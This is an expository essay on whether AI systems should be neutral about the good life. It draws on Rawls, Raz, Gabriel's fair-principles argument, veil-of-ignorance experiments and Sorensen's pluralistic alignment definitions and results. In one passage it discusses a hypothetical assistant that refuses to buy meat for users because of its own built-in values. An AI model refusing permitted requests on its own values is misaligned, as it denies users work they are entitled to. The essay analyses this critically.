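# Iason Gabriel and the pluralistic alignment researchers on neutrality about the good life

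## What it means to be neutral about the good life

Neutrality about the good life, applied to AI, is the idea that a system should not favour one view of what makes a human life go well over the others. The issue arises when people ask a system for help with their own lives. Suppose a lawyer who works seventy hours a week asks a chatbot for a plan to work eighty. The chatbot could write the plan, since that is what the lawyer says they want. It could steer the lawyer towards sleep and old friends, on the grounds that these are good for people whatever they say they want. Or its designers could try to make it take no side on what a good life is, and they would then have to decide what taking no side means.

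Neutrality about the good life is a question in AI alignment, which means making an AI system act on the right goals or values. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, separates the technical part of alignment, how to give a system values that it reliably acts on, from the normative part, which values to give it. He also distinguishes an agent that does what its user intends from one that does what is good for the user, and asks what the agent should do when the user lacks important information or reasons badly.

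Stated preferences are what people say they want, as opposed to what their choices reveal or what is good for them. A conception of the good is a view of what makes a human life go well. A nun, a hedonist and a mountaineer who lives for the next summit each have one. Flourishing is a life going well as a whole. On an objective conception of flourishing, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), philosophers who hold this view deny both that a thing is good because people desire it and that pleasant experiences are the only goods. They disagree with hedonists, who think pleasure is what counts, and with desire-satisfaction theorists, who think a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want.

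A chatbot that serves users' stated preferences may still rest on a contested view of the good life. Its designer might have built it to do as users ask because they think a life goes well when people get what they want. This is the desire-satisfaction theory, which many people reject. Another designer might build the same chatbot because they think a company has no business judging users' lives. Users would get the same answers from both, but only the second designer has a neutral reason for the design. Whether the chatbot counts as neutral therefore depends on whether we judge its behavior or its designer's reasons. Political philosophers have debated the same question about the state since the 1970s.

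### Rawls and the fact of disagreement

Liberal neutrality is the principle that a powerful institution, normally the state, should not favour one conception of the good over others. Arneson (2003) explains in *Liberal neutrality on the good* that its defenders see it as an extension of religious tolerance, so they think a state that stays out of disputes about God should also stay out of disputes about what makes life worth living. The most relevant version here is that of the American philosopher John Rawls.

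Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, first published in 1993, starts from what he calls the fact of reasonable pluralism. Where institutions are free, people who reason well will go on holding different and incompatible doctrines. Rawls regards this as the normal result of freedom, so more discussion will not end it. He is concerned with comprehensive doctrines, which are religious, philosophical or moral views that cover much of life, including what is worth having, what sort of character to cultivate and how to treat friends and family. Catholicism and utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, are examples. The standard for being "reasonable" is fairly low. The basic requirement is that a doctrine's adherents accept constitutional democracy and its legitimate laws, even if they are quite wrong about God or happiness.

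If people will not agree on a comprehensive doctrine, they need something narrower to agree on. In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (2001) proposes a political conception of justice, which consists of principles for society's basic institutions that people can state without drawing on any one religion or philosophy. An overlapping consensus exists when adherents of opposing reasonable doctrines endorse the same political conception for their own moral or religious reasons. A Catholic may support freedom of worship because forced faith is worthless, and a utilitarian because persecution makes people miserable. Rawls first looks for principles that make sense on their own as fair terms among citizens, and then asks whether they can win support. He insists that the consensus is not a bargain between factions, and he rejects surveying the doctrines people actually hold to find a compromise among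 them.

None of this requires Rawls to deny that there is a truth about the good life. He considers someone who rejects constitutional government because they accept Pope Boniface VIII's doctrine of 1302 that there is no salvation outside the Church. Rawls calls this person unreasonable, because political power belongs to all citizens equally and this person wants to use it to force a contested view on the rest, but he leaves open whether the doctrine is true. He adds that people can, without contradiction, believe their own doctrine is true and still think it unreasonable to enforce it. He applies this to liberals too, arguing that a free society organised around any comprehensive doctrine, even a liberal one, would need oppressive state power to stay that way.

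The argument depends heavily on coercion. Citizens are born into a state and cannot easily leave it, and the state backs its laws with force. Rawls therefore requires public justification, which means giving reasons that those subject to power can accept, only from judges, officials and candidates for office, and only when they discuss fundamental political questions. Churches, universities and newspapers may promote whatever vision of life they like. A commercial chatbot looks at first sight more like a newspaper than a supreme court, and anyone who wants to hold it to Rawls's standard has to explain why that resemblance is misleading.

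### Justification, aim and effect

Suppose a state pays for an opera house out of general taxes. Whether the state has stayed neutral depends on which of three definitions of neutrality applies. The definitions below follow Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012).

- Neutrality of justification concerns the reason for a policy. The state violates it when its fundamental reason includes a judgment about the worth of a particular conception of the good. A minister who funds the opera because a life with great music is a better life violates it. One who funds it because visitors fill the hotels does not.
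- Neutrality of aim concerns what the state is trying to bring about. The state violates it when it adopts a policy in order to make some conception of the good more or less successful, for instance to turn more citizens into devotees of high culture.
- Neutrality of effect concerns results. The state violates it when a policy leaves one conception of the good more successful than its rivals, relative to some baseline, and the state does nothing to even things up. Almost any opera subsidy will do this, since it gives opera lovers cheaper seats and gives football supporters nothing.

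Aim and justification are harder to separate than the list suggests. The minister might want more opera-goers only because he believes they commit fewer crimes. Patten discusses a parallel case, in which legislators establish the majority church to make the state look more legitimate and have no opinion on whether its teaching is true. He thinks their aim and their justification are both neutral, since they seek legitimacy. The philosopher Matthew Kramer holds that means count too, so officials who elevate one religion for the sake of peace have still intended to elevate it. Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, objects that people can intend a means without intending everything it causes. If compulsory school prayers calmed the country but put a generation off religion, the legislators would still have achieved everything they intended.

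In the fifth lecture of *Political Liberalism*, Rawls accepts neutrality of aim for his theory but gives up neutrality of effect. In a passage that Tahzib quotes, he calls neutrality of effect "impracticable" because a society's basic institutions are bound to influence which doctrines gain followers, and it is futile to try to cancel that influence. He also denies that his theory has what he calls neutrality of procedure. Some writers use "procedure" for roughly what Patten calls justification, so readers may mistakenly conclude that Rawls abandoned neutrality of justification too.

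Rawls's theory is neutral, at least in the sense defined above. He asks which principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, which hides from them their own position and beliefs, including their conception of the good. The argument for the principles therefore does not presuppose that any such conception is true, as the entry *Neutrality* (2014) in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon* explains. It does presuppose other moral values. The people behind the veil have an interest in developing two capacities, one for a sense of justice and one for forming a conception of the good. *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (Rawls 1988) lists five ideas of the good that the theory uses, among them the political virtues. Thomas Nagel objected early on that the set-up tacitly assumes an individualist ideal, on which the best thing in life is to pursue one's own path unimpeded. His objection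 is not easy to dismiss, and it shows why Rawls could not claim that his theory used no values at all. By the time of *Political Liberalism*, he did not claim this.

Rawls is fairly strict about public funding for the opera house. In Patten's reconstruction of the argument of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the state may fund the arts from general taxes if doing so supports the social conditions of justice. If opera is only something some citizens enjoy, they should pay for it in proportion to how much they benefit, because taxing everyone would make people who are indifferent to opera subsidise those who enjoy it.

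Each kind of neutrality has trouble with ordinary cases. Neutrality of effect is too demanding. Freedom of speech and association makes it harder for dull or unpopular ways of living to survive, because people can leave them, but liberals do not think they owe those ways of living compensation. The baseline is also hard to choose. Tahzib imagines Britain as 60% Christian, 25% atheist, 5% Muslim and 2% Hindu. If equality is the baseline, the state should apparently try to even out the number of believers in each faith. If the present shares are the baseline, the state preserves whatever past favouritism produced. Neutrality of justification is too permissive, since it can allow a government to set up a national church for the sake of public order, even though doing so clearly favours one religion.

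Patten responds with a further notion, neutrality of treatment, under which the state must accommodate rival conceptions of the good equally but need not make them equally successful. A council that opens its field to any team sport treats softball and cricket alike, even if there are too few cricketers for a match. Patten acknowledges that this rule rests on the value of a fair opportunity for people to live by the conception of the good they actually have. Weightier considerations can override it, and it doesn't protect people whose conception of the good involves denying that opportunity to others. This seems the easiest notion to apply to a chatbot, which would satisfy it by helping a would-be monk and a would-be banker with equal care, however few of its users wanted to be monks.

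A chatbot can also avoid taking sides by refusing to answer, but this makes it less useful. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, describe an evaluation by Fisher and colleagues of techniques for approximating political neutrality, which covered nine language models and 7,314 political queries. Refusing to answer scored 100% on safety but poorly on usefulness. A chatbot that declined to discuss the lawyer's working hours would have much the same problem, although politics and the good life are different subjects.

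### Raz and the case against neutrality

Perfectionism is the view that institutions may promote lives that are objectively good. Its best-known modern defence is Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). The book's chapter on neutrality includes a section on the impossibility of strict political neutrality and ends with one called "From Neutrality to Pluralism". Raz (1939–2022), a legal and political philosopher, was a liberal who prized personal autonomy, but he thought that a government should encourage valuable ways of living and discourage worthless ones. He warned that strict neutrality would threaten the survival of "many cherished aspects of our culture" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Opera, for example, might not survive long on ticket sales alone. Finnis (2025), in *Joseph Raz*, records that Raz later resisted the label "perfectionist" but still rejected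 neutrality as a foundation for politics.

Raz was a perfectionist, but he was also a value pluralist and did not believe in one best life. He thought that there are many real goods, that no single life can contain them all, and that reason often cannot rank the lives built around them. A life rich in friendship and a life of scholarship may both be excellent without either being better. Even autonomy, which Raz valued highly, was in his view inconsistent with some other valuable forms of life.

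People often confuse value pluralism with neutrality and with reasonable pluralism. Value pluralism is a claim about what is good, reasonable pluralism is a claim about what free people will believe, and neutrality is a rule that institutions should not rank conceptions of the good. A devout believer who is certain that only one way of life is worth living can still want the state to be neutral. A value pluralist can want the state to support opera, chess clubs and mountain rescue while discouraging compulsive gambling. This is roughly the position of Raz, who accepted value pluralism and rejected neutrality.

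The philosopher Steven Wall has formulated a restricted principle of neutrality that perfectionists can accept. It holds that a state that promotes the good should be neutral between ideals that reason cannot rank as better or worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out in full. The principle covers the musician and the scholar but does not protect ways of life that are simply bad, so applying it requires someone to decide which ways of life are bad.

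The deeper disagreement is about respect. Defenders of neutrality argue that people's convictions about the meaning of life are so central to who they are that a government which publicly disparages those convictions treats the people who hold them as lesser citizens. Raz's side answers that people can change their minds, so a government that favours a sound ideal and gives its true reasons addresses citizens as rational beings, and may show them more respect than one that keeps quiet. Both sides agree that people's ability to reason deserves respect, but they disagree about whether their reasonable but mistaken conclusions deserve it too. The same question arises for the lawyer's chatbot if the lawyer is wrong about what working eighty hours a week will do for them.

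In a 2020 paper, Gabriel brought the Rawlsian side of this debate to AI alignment, arguing that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than to identify the true moral theory. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and co-authors, who thank Gabriel for comments, made a related idea technical by defining three ways a model can be pluralistic. Neither paper is purely a defence of neutrality.

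## Gabriel's argument for fair principles instead of one moral doctrine

Some AI researchers hope that finding the true moral theory, perhaps after long reflection and with AI's help, would settle which values to give AI. In the final part of his 2020 paper, Gabriel argues against this approach in roughly five steps.

1. No moral theory that anyone can now name is likely to be the whole truth about morality.
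2. Even if someone found the true theory, they could not bring everyone else to accept it by evidence and reason alone.
3. Building AI on a single moral doctrine would therefore impose values on people who disagree with it.
4. When the technology is powerful, this can become a form of domination.
5. Designers should therefore look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair.

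Gabriel supports the claim about existing theories by noting that each major candidate, at least in Western philosophy, either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some known cases or leaves too much open. Utilitarianism, for instance, seems to allow punishing a scapegoat to prevent a riot. But his argument relies more on the claim about persuasion. A devout Catholic will believe that the whole truth has been found, but can still accept that argument alone will not convert everyone else.

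One alternative is for designers to hedge between theories. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss a rule called "maximise expected choiceworthiness". The designer gives each moral theory a probability, multiplies it by how good that theory takes an action to be, and adds up the results:

EC(a) = p₁ × CW₁(a) + p₂ × CW₂(a) + …

The AI then takes the action with the highest total. Steingrüber and Baum think a rule like this might justify an AI's constraints without any vote. Gabriel answered a similar proposal in a 2020 footnote, saying that people who hedge still have to convince others that their conclusions are valid. A designer who gives utilitarianism a 60% probability and Catholicism 5% will have about as much trouble convincing Catholics as one who is certain of utilitarianism.

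Designers can also build a moral doctrine into an AI system without meaning to. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, and Gabriel thinks this probably makes it easier to align AI with moral theories based on maximising something, such as utilitarianism, than with theories based on individual rights.

None of the five steps mentions flourishing. Gabriel is arguing about moral doctrines in general, and his opening examples are utilitarian and Kantian. He connects the argument to the good life when he remarks that, even if someone had discovered the truth about morality, there would still be principled disagreement "about how best to live". Many moral doctrines include a view of the good life (classical utilitarians, for example, think it consists in happiness), so an AI built on one of them would favour that view. The conclusion that AI should not favour any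 conception of flourishing also requires that people disagree about flourishing in the same reasonable and lasting way. This is plausible for the choice between a monastery and a bank but less so for health and friendship, and Gabriel himself thinks that disagreement about well-being is relatively narrow. His argument therefore supports neutrality between ambitious ideals of life more than neutrality about basic goods.

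### Disagreement about justice

People also disagree about justice. Libertarians and egalitarians have argued for decades over whether taxing the rich to help the poor is a duty or a kind of theft, and both sides include intelligent people arguing in good faith. If reasonable disagreement is a reason not to build AI on hedonism, it also seems to be a reason not to build it on a theory of fairness. Gabriel acknowledges that people who all want AI to be "fair" may disagree about whether fairness covers only procedures, such as avoiding biased decisions, or also who gains and loses from the technology.

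A poll by the AI company Anthropic, which Schuster and Kilov (2025) describe in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, gives some evidence that people do not easily agree about justice. Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to help choose rules for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements, cast 38,252 votes, and agreed on most of the statements. But two groups of opinion emerged, and they split over three questions of justice: whether AI should prioritise marginalised communities, whether it should correct historical injustices, and whether the common good should come before individual rights. Anthropic did not ask people to rank conceptions of the good life, so the poll does not show whether people disagree more about those or about justice.

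Gabriel's partial answer is to set aside every contested doctrine, about justice as well as the good, and look for a fair way of choosing principles. But people can also dispute what counts as a fair way of choosing. Gabriel starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, which a believer in rule by clergy would reject. Steingrüber and Baum call this a bootstrapping problem, since any democratic procedure has to assume some values, such as an equal vote, before it can justify anything. Schuster and Kilov avoid the problem by defining a moral disagreement as reasonable only if the views on both sides are compatible with basic liberal values like tolerance and individual rights. That definition makes agreement easier to reach, but it is itself a moral position.

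A better reason for treating justice and the good differently is that it is harder for designers to avoid taking a position on justice. A system that decides who gets a loan has to follow some rule about who gets what, but a chatbot can help one user apply to a monastery and another apply to a bank without taking a position on which life is better. This reason is practical and does not show that people agree more about justice. It also doesn't apply in every case. A chatbot that plans an eighty-hour week for a lawyer has to either mention sleep or leave it out, and either choice involves a view about how to live.

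### Products that people can decline

One could object that building a chatbot on a doctrine does not impose that doctrine on people who disagree, since nobody has to use a particular chatbot. Steingrüber and Baum examine this objection through the example of an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because of its built-in values. If users can easily buy the meat themselves or switch to another assistant, they are no more coerced than customers of a vegan supermarket. But if the assistant has become the standard way to shop and doing without it is very difficult, its values do restrict what people can do. Responsibility then lies with the people who set the constraints and use the AI to impose them.

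On this account, the remedy may be competition rather than fair principles. If many assistants were built on different values, people could avoid the ones they dislike. But the assistants must really differ. Ten competing chatbots that all nudged the lawyer towards the same idea of a balanced life would offer very little choice. Steingrüber and Baum therefore recommend safeguards against both monopolies and AI systems that are too uniformly aligned.

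Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI is now part of what Rawls calls the basic structure of society, the main institutions that assign rights and duties and distribute the benefits of cooperation. Courts use algorithms to help decide on bail and parole, welfare agencies to decide who is eligible for support, and banks to decide who gets a mortgage. Gabriel thinks such systems meet both of Rawls's grounds for applying principles of justice, because they profoundly affect people's life chances and also affect what Rawls calls background justice, the conditions that stop many separate transactions from adding up to inequalities that threaten citizens' equal standing. A prisoner seeking parole cannot choose to be assessed by a different algorithm. Gabriel concludes that those who deploy AI in these settings need a public rationale for it,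 and that a company's private goals are not enough.

The reply works better for parole than for chatbots. Gabriel thinks search engines and recommendation systems probably have profound enough effects, since they influence people's beliefs and even their desires, but he is unsure whether they matter for background justice in the same way. He calls attempts to extend principles of distributive justice to a wider range of AI "somewhat inconclusive". He also suggests, following the political theorist Langdon Winner, that a technology with very large effects may require public consultation whether or not it belongs to the basic structure.

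Gabriel responds to the worry that this would crowd out private experiments by arguing that individual liberty depends on regulating practices that could interfere with it. That seems true of surveillance and manipulation, but it does not obviously apply to a company that makes a Catholic chatbot for Catholics who want one. Neutrality would forbid the company from favouring a conception of the good, even though its users freely chose the chatbot because it favours one.

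In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) extend the demand for justification. They criticise two popular accounts of alignment, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They think both are incomplete, because neither gives enough guidance when an AI system works in many domains and affects several parties. They also think both have the wrong kind of justification, because neither takes seriously the need to justify AI to the people it affects, who have different beliefs about value. They propose aligning AI with principles produced by fair processes, which they believe can meet the required standard of public justification and allow for differences in context.

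The lawyer's case shows this incompleteness, because "be helpful" does not determine whether it is more helpful to write the plan or to question it, or how much the lawyer's children count. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contains an earlier form of the idea, in which principles determine how far the claims of the user, the developer and society extend. The point about justification is more contestable. If influence is enough to require justification, the requirement also applies to the newspapers and churches that Rawls exempted, so Gabriel and Keeling need to explain why AI's influence is special. The best candidates are probably the scale of AI and the difficulty of avoiding it.

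### Human rights

Gabriel proposes three ways of finding fair principles, and thinks they could be combined. One is to look for a global overlapping consensus. He argues that aligning AI with the principles of justice of each society that uses it would not be enough, because some societies have oppressive principles, decent societies can still conflict with one another, and AI may be as hard to divide along national borders as the internet.

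Gabriel thinks human rights are the most promising candidate for fair global principles, since people support them for different reasons. Some believe life is sacred, some see rights as part of a contract between citizens and the state, and others think respecting rights promotes welfare. Supporters have also found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

Gabriel admits that this consensus may be too thin. Negative rights, such as the right not to suffer violence, have wide support but leave many decisions open. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, give designers more guidance but have less support. Human rights also apply mainly to how states treat individuals, so it is unclear what they require of a machine. A short list of rights is partly an advantage because it leaves people free to pursue different ideas of the good life, whether as monks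 or as bankers. But it also gives designers little guidance on narrower questions, such as what a chatbot should say about working eighty hours a week.

Gabriel also looks for agreement in existing codes of AI ethics. He cites a review of 84 documents by Jobin and colleagues, which found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But he concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI may be premature, because the codes interpret these principles differently, private companies wrote the largest share of the codes, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia had little part in the discussion.

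### The veil of ignorance

Gabriel's second proposal is to ask which principles people would choose for AI behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. He expects them to choose safety and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want opportunities for human control, and might require AI to benefit the worst-off. He admits that people cannot choose rules for a technology without knowing what it will be. They might want different principles for a personal assistant, a consumer service and a system that runs public welfare.

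Gabriel later helped to test the idea in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023), which recruited 2,508 UK residents online and analysed the choices of 2,101 of them. Each participant joined a tree-harvesting game with an AI assistant and three other players, who were really bots. The four players had fields with different numbers of trees, and a bigger harvest earned a bigger bonus. The participant chose a principle for the assistant to follow, either helping the most disadvantaged players or collecting as many trees as possible for the group. One set of participants chose before learning which field was theirs, and a control group chose afterwards.

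| Study | Recruited | What was different | Odds ratio for choosing to help the worst-off, veil against control (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the game | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Same design, larger sample | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Playable game with moving figures | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
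| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

An odds ratio above 1 means that people behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle favouring the worst-off. The small first study probably exaggerated the effect, since the two large ones found ratios between 2 and 3. Gabriel and McKee (2023), in *How can we build human values into AI?*, wrote that the pattern appeared in all five versions of the game, which overstates the result of the last version.

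The researchers then moved participants to a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In study 2, among those who had chosen to help the worst-off and now stood to gain by switching, 66% of the veil group kept to their choice, compared with 30% of the control group. People who had chosen to maximise the harvest showed no such difference (29% and 33%). Participants behind the veil also mentioned fairness more often when they explained their choices. In study 1, mentioning fairness predicted participants' choices much better than their attitude to risk or their politics did.

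We can learn little from these experiments about neutrality between conceptions of the good. Weidinger and colleagues hid only the participants' positions in the game. Participants still knew their religion, their ambitions and everything else they believed about how to live. They were also dividing trees that paid a bonus, and money is useful to people with very different ways of life. The experiments test whether people share more fairly when they don't know their own position. To test neutrality, researchers would have to ask people to choose rules for an assistant that gives advice about life, not knowing whether they themselves will turn out to be devout or secular. This would be hard to arrange, because researchers cannot randomly assign people a faith the way they can assign them a field in the game.

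The disagreement about justice extends to what people would choose behind the veil. Rawls predicted that they would give priority to the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise the total return. Most of the veil participants chose as Rawls predicted, but they had only two options, and Weidinger and colleagues note that earlier experiments found support for mixtures of the two.

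### Voting and adding up preferences

Gabriel's third proposal comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual views into a collective decision. An AI system could collect people's preferences and add them up as it goes along. Gabriel doubts that this would work well, since preferences are often inconsistent and adding them up ignores how benefits are distributed. There is also a mathematical obstacle, which the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. Suppose three people rank what an assistant should encourage:

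- Ann: work, family, prayer
- Ben: family, prayer, work
- Cal: prayer, work, family

Ann and Cal prefer work to family, Ann and Ben prefer family to prayer, and Ben and Cal prefer prayer to work. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority has no consistent ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved a more general result. Gabriel takes such theorems to show that any rule for combining individual rankings into a consistent collective one violates some mild condition of reasonableness.

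In the democratic version, people discuss and vote on the high-level principles that govern an AI system. Gabriel likes that a vote can confer legitimacy because people have actually endorsed the principles, whereas the veil of ignorance relies on what they would endorse. He admits that this approach leaves open who should vote, whether individuals or states should be represented, and how to choose the voting procedure. Steingrüber and Baum add that people who disagree deeply may agree only on a lowest common denominator, which is too little to regulate an AI system. Adding more rules would again impose values on people who did not accept them.

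Voting is also the least neutral of Gabriel's three procedures. In a fair election, a Catholic majority could vote for an assistant that recommends Mass on Sundays, which would favour one conception of the good. Only the veil of ignorance is designed to stop people from using their own conception when they choose. A defender of neutrality who prefers voting has to list the things that majorities may not decide and justify that list.

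### From principles to answers

Schuster and Kilov doubt that current methods of training AI would give dissenters a reason to accept the results, even if a fair procedure did produce a set of principles. They distinguish two reasons for accepting a decision one disagrees with. The reason is moral if the system is likely to be right, as when a passenger trusts a pilot. It is political if the decision came from a legitimate procedure, as when the losers of an election accept the winner. Schuster and Kilov argue that three common training methods provide neither reason.

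With crowdsourcing, developers train a system on the moral judgments of large numbers of people. A similar method lets systems trained on clear photographs identify blurred faces better than people can. But researchers can check a blurred face against a known photograph, and nobody has a comparable check for controversial moral questions. If most people in the crowd undervalue old people, the system will learn to do the same. Taking part also differs from voting, because someone who judges a series of imaginary transplant cases does not know what policy the system will draw from their answers and has not debated that policy with anyone.

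Written constitutions, lists of principles that developers use in training, are more transparent. Schuster and Kilov accept that a public vote on the list would give people a political reason to accept the principles themselves, but they object to how the trained system may apply them. They imagine a system for advising judges that has the common good in its constitution and turns out to recommend long prison sentences for minor drug offences. The voters did not choose this, could not have foreseen it and may not be able to find out why it happened.

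Steingrüber and Baum reply that Schuster and Kilov have confused the two parts of alignment. Crowdsourcing, human feedback and constitutions are technical methods for giving a system values, and each is compatible with a democratic or an expert choice of those values. The correction is fair, so the objection does not refute Gabriel's procedures. The difficulty about constitutions remains, however, because people could agree on a principle for fair reasons and still have no reason to accept how a trained system applies it.

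Legislation has a milder form of the same problem, since voters do not control how officials apply a law. Schuster and Kilov use this comparison in their proposal. People accept many decisions by unelected officials because elected bodies oversee the officials and because the officials can give reasons that others can contest. They suggest the same two conditions for AI, and add that the reasons a system gives must be the ones that produced its decision. A chatbot that brought up sleep with the lawyer would have to be able to explain why, and the lawyer would need some way to challenge the explanation.

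Daniel Bashir objects that Gabriel mostly leaves aside who would control the procedures for choosing principles and who would put those principles into practice. At present, AI companies largely do both. Pope Leo XIV criticised this arrangement in his 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*. According to Steven Umbrello, the Pope argues that however well companies align AI with privately chosen values, this is insufficient because they choose those values outside public deliberation. The Pope and Gabriel, a Rawlsian philosopher, reach a similar conclusion from very different starting points, which is the kind of agreement Gabriel hopes for.

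The remaining method Schuster and Kilov criticize is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare a model's possible answers and developers train the model towards the answers the raters prefer. Developers usually combine these comparisons into a single measure of quality and treat disagreement between raters as noise, so the majority view wins. If raters split 600 to 400 over whether the chatbot should question the lawyer's plan, the training pushes the model towards the view of the 600, and the other view may disappear from its answers.

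## Pluralistic alignment: three ways a model can reflect disagreement

Pluralistic alignment is the project of building AI systems that preserve this kind of disagreement. In *Position*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) wrote the definitions that most researchers now start from. They want pluralism for several reasons, including that users want to customise AI systems and that many societies value competing perspectives for their own sake. They do not argue that AI should be neutral about the good life, and they leave open whose values a model should follow.

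Suppose an accountant asks a chatbot, "Should I leave my career to enter a monastery?" Call the question x and the model M.

### Overton pluralism

An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if nearly everyone would agree with it. It is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. How long a monastery's trial period lasts has a correct answer, but whether the accountant should join does not. If R is the set of all pairs of a question and a reasonable answer to it, the Overton window for x is

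W(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}

and the model is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x). Its response then contains every answer in the window and nothing from outside it.

The window for the accountant might contain four answers:

- Go, if the sense of a calling has lasted.
- Wait, and spend a few months as a guest of the monastery.
- Stay, because people can serve God in an ordinary job.
- Stay, because there is no God to serve and monks give up real goods for nothing.

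The model would explain all four without recommending one. This comes closest to neutrality of the three kinds of pluralism, because the model doesn't choose among reasonable answers. But someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and Sorensen and colleagues say the result is fairer than a single answer but don't claim it is completely neutral.

### Steerable pluralism

A steerable model adopts a perspective on request. Let A be a set of attributes, such as cultures, schools of thought or particular values. The model is steerable with respect to A if, for any attribute a in A, its response M(x, a) to a query x faithfully reflects a. If the accountant asks for a Benedictine view, the response covers how monks test a vocation, and if the request is for a hedonist view, it covers whether monastery life would be pleasant.

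This kind of pluralism is neutral in a different way, because it leaves the choice of perspective to the user. The developer still decides which attributes to allow and has to choose a default for users who don't name one. An accountant who already thinks as a Benedictine can ask for Benedictine advice, but many people would ask this question because they don't know which perspective is theirs. Steering also risks stereotyping, since a model that always recommended the monastery when asked for a Catholic view would misrepresent the many Catholics who would advise staying.

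Sorensen and colleagues also propose tests of whether a model can be steered between several objectives, for example by maximising a weighted sum:

f = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + …

A user could then put more weight on contemplation and less on income. The researchers acknowledge that this conflicts with many value pluralists' view that some values cannot be traded off against each other. Raz would have objected for this reason, since he thought that reason often cannot rank good lives.

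### Distributional pluralism

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer to a question x about as often as a chosen population G does. In symbols, P_M(y | x) ≈ P_G(y | x) for every answer y. Suppose pollsters asked two populations the accountant's question and got the shares below, which are invented.

| Answer | All adults in a country (invented) | Weekly churchgoers (invented) |
|---|---|---|
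| Stay in your career | 60% | 35% |
| Try a long retreat first | 30% | 45% |
| Enter the monastery | 10% | 20% |

If G is all adults and 1,000 people ask the question, the model tells about 600 of them to stay, 300 to try a retreat and 100 to enter. Each person hears one verdict, and chance determines which. This is a poor way to give advice, and it isn't neutral between the answers, since users hear the majority view six times as often as the monastic one. If G is changed to weekly churchgoers, a user is then twice as likely to hear "enter", so whoever chooses the population strongly influences the advice.

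Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for simulating populations, such as when researchers try out a survey. Even then, a model can match the population as a whole but misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose some option. A model that swaps these percentages, for example by advising most secular users to take religious vows and most devout users to keep their jobs, still matches the overall 50–50 split.

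Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may not be able to satisfy all three definitions. A model that always lists four answers cannot also reply with a plain "stay" 60% of the time.

### What alignment training does to disagreement

Sorensen and colleagues suspected that standard alignment training makes models less distributionally pluralistic. A model first learns to predict text written by many people. If 60% of them would write one thing and 10% another, the model predicts best by giving those answers probabilities close to those percentages. Alignment training then rewards the answers that raters prefer, and nothing in it pushes the model to match the percentages.

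They tested this by comparing models' answers with people's answers to multiple-choice surveys, using the Jensen-Shannon distance. If P is the human distribution, Q is the model's and A is the average of the two, the distance is

√(½ KL(P‖A) + ½ KL(Q‖A)), where KL(P‖A) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/A(y))

With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. A model whose answers were 90% "stay" and 10% "retreat" would be at a distance of 0.33 from the invented poll of all adults. If its answers were all "stay", the distance would be 0.49.

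The table gives their results for American respondents to a survey of opinions and for an international sample who took a 120-question personality test.

| Model | US opinions, before → after alignment | Personality test, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.37 → 0.51 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

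The distance rose in every case except GPT-3 on the personality test. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about GPT-3 because they could not confirm that OpenAI had made the "after" model from the "before" model. For scale, Japanese and American respondents were 0.26 apart on the opinion survey, and every model was further than that from the Americans, both before and after alignment.

The problem persisted in later models. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models a few examples, such as one person's survey answers, and had them predict the next answer. The versions with standard post-training were significantly less accurate than the pretrained versions in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. The team then trained the pretrained models on data from more than 40 sources, with many answers from the same person or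 population in each example. The resulting models usually predicted people's answers at least as well as the pretrained models and often matched the distribution of human answers better, so post-training does not have to make models less pluralistic.

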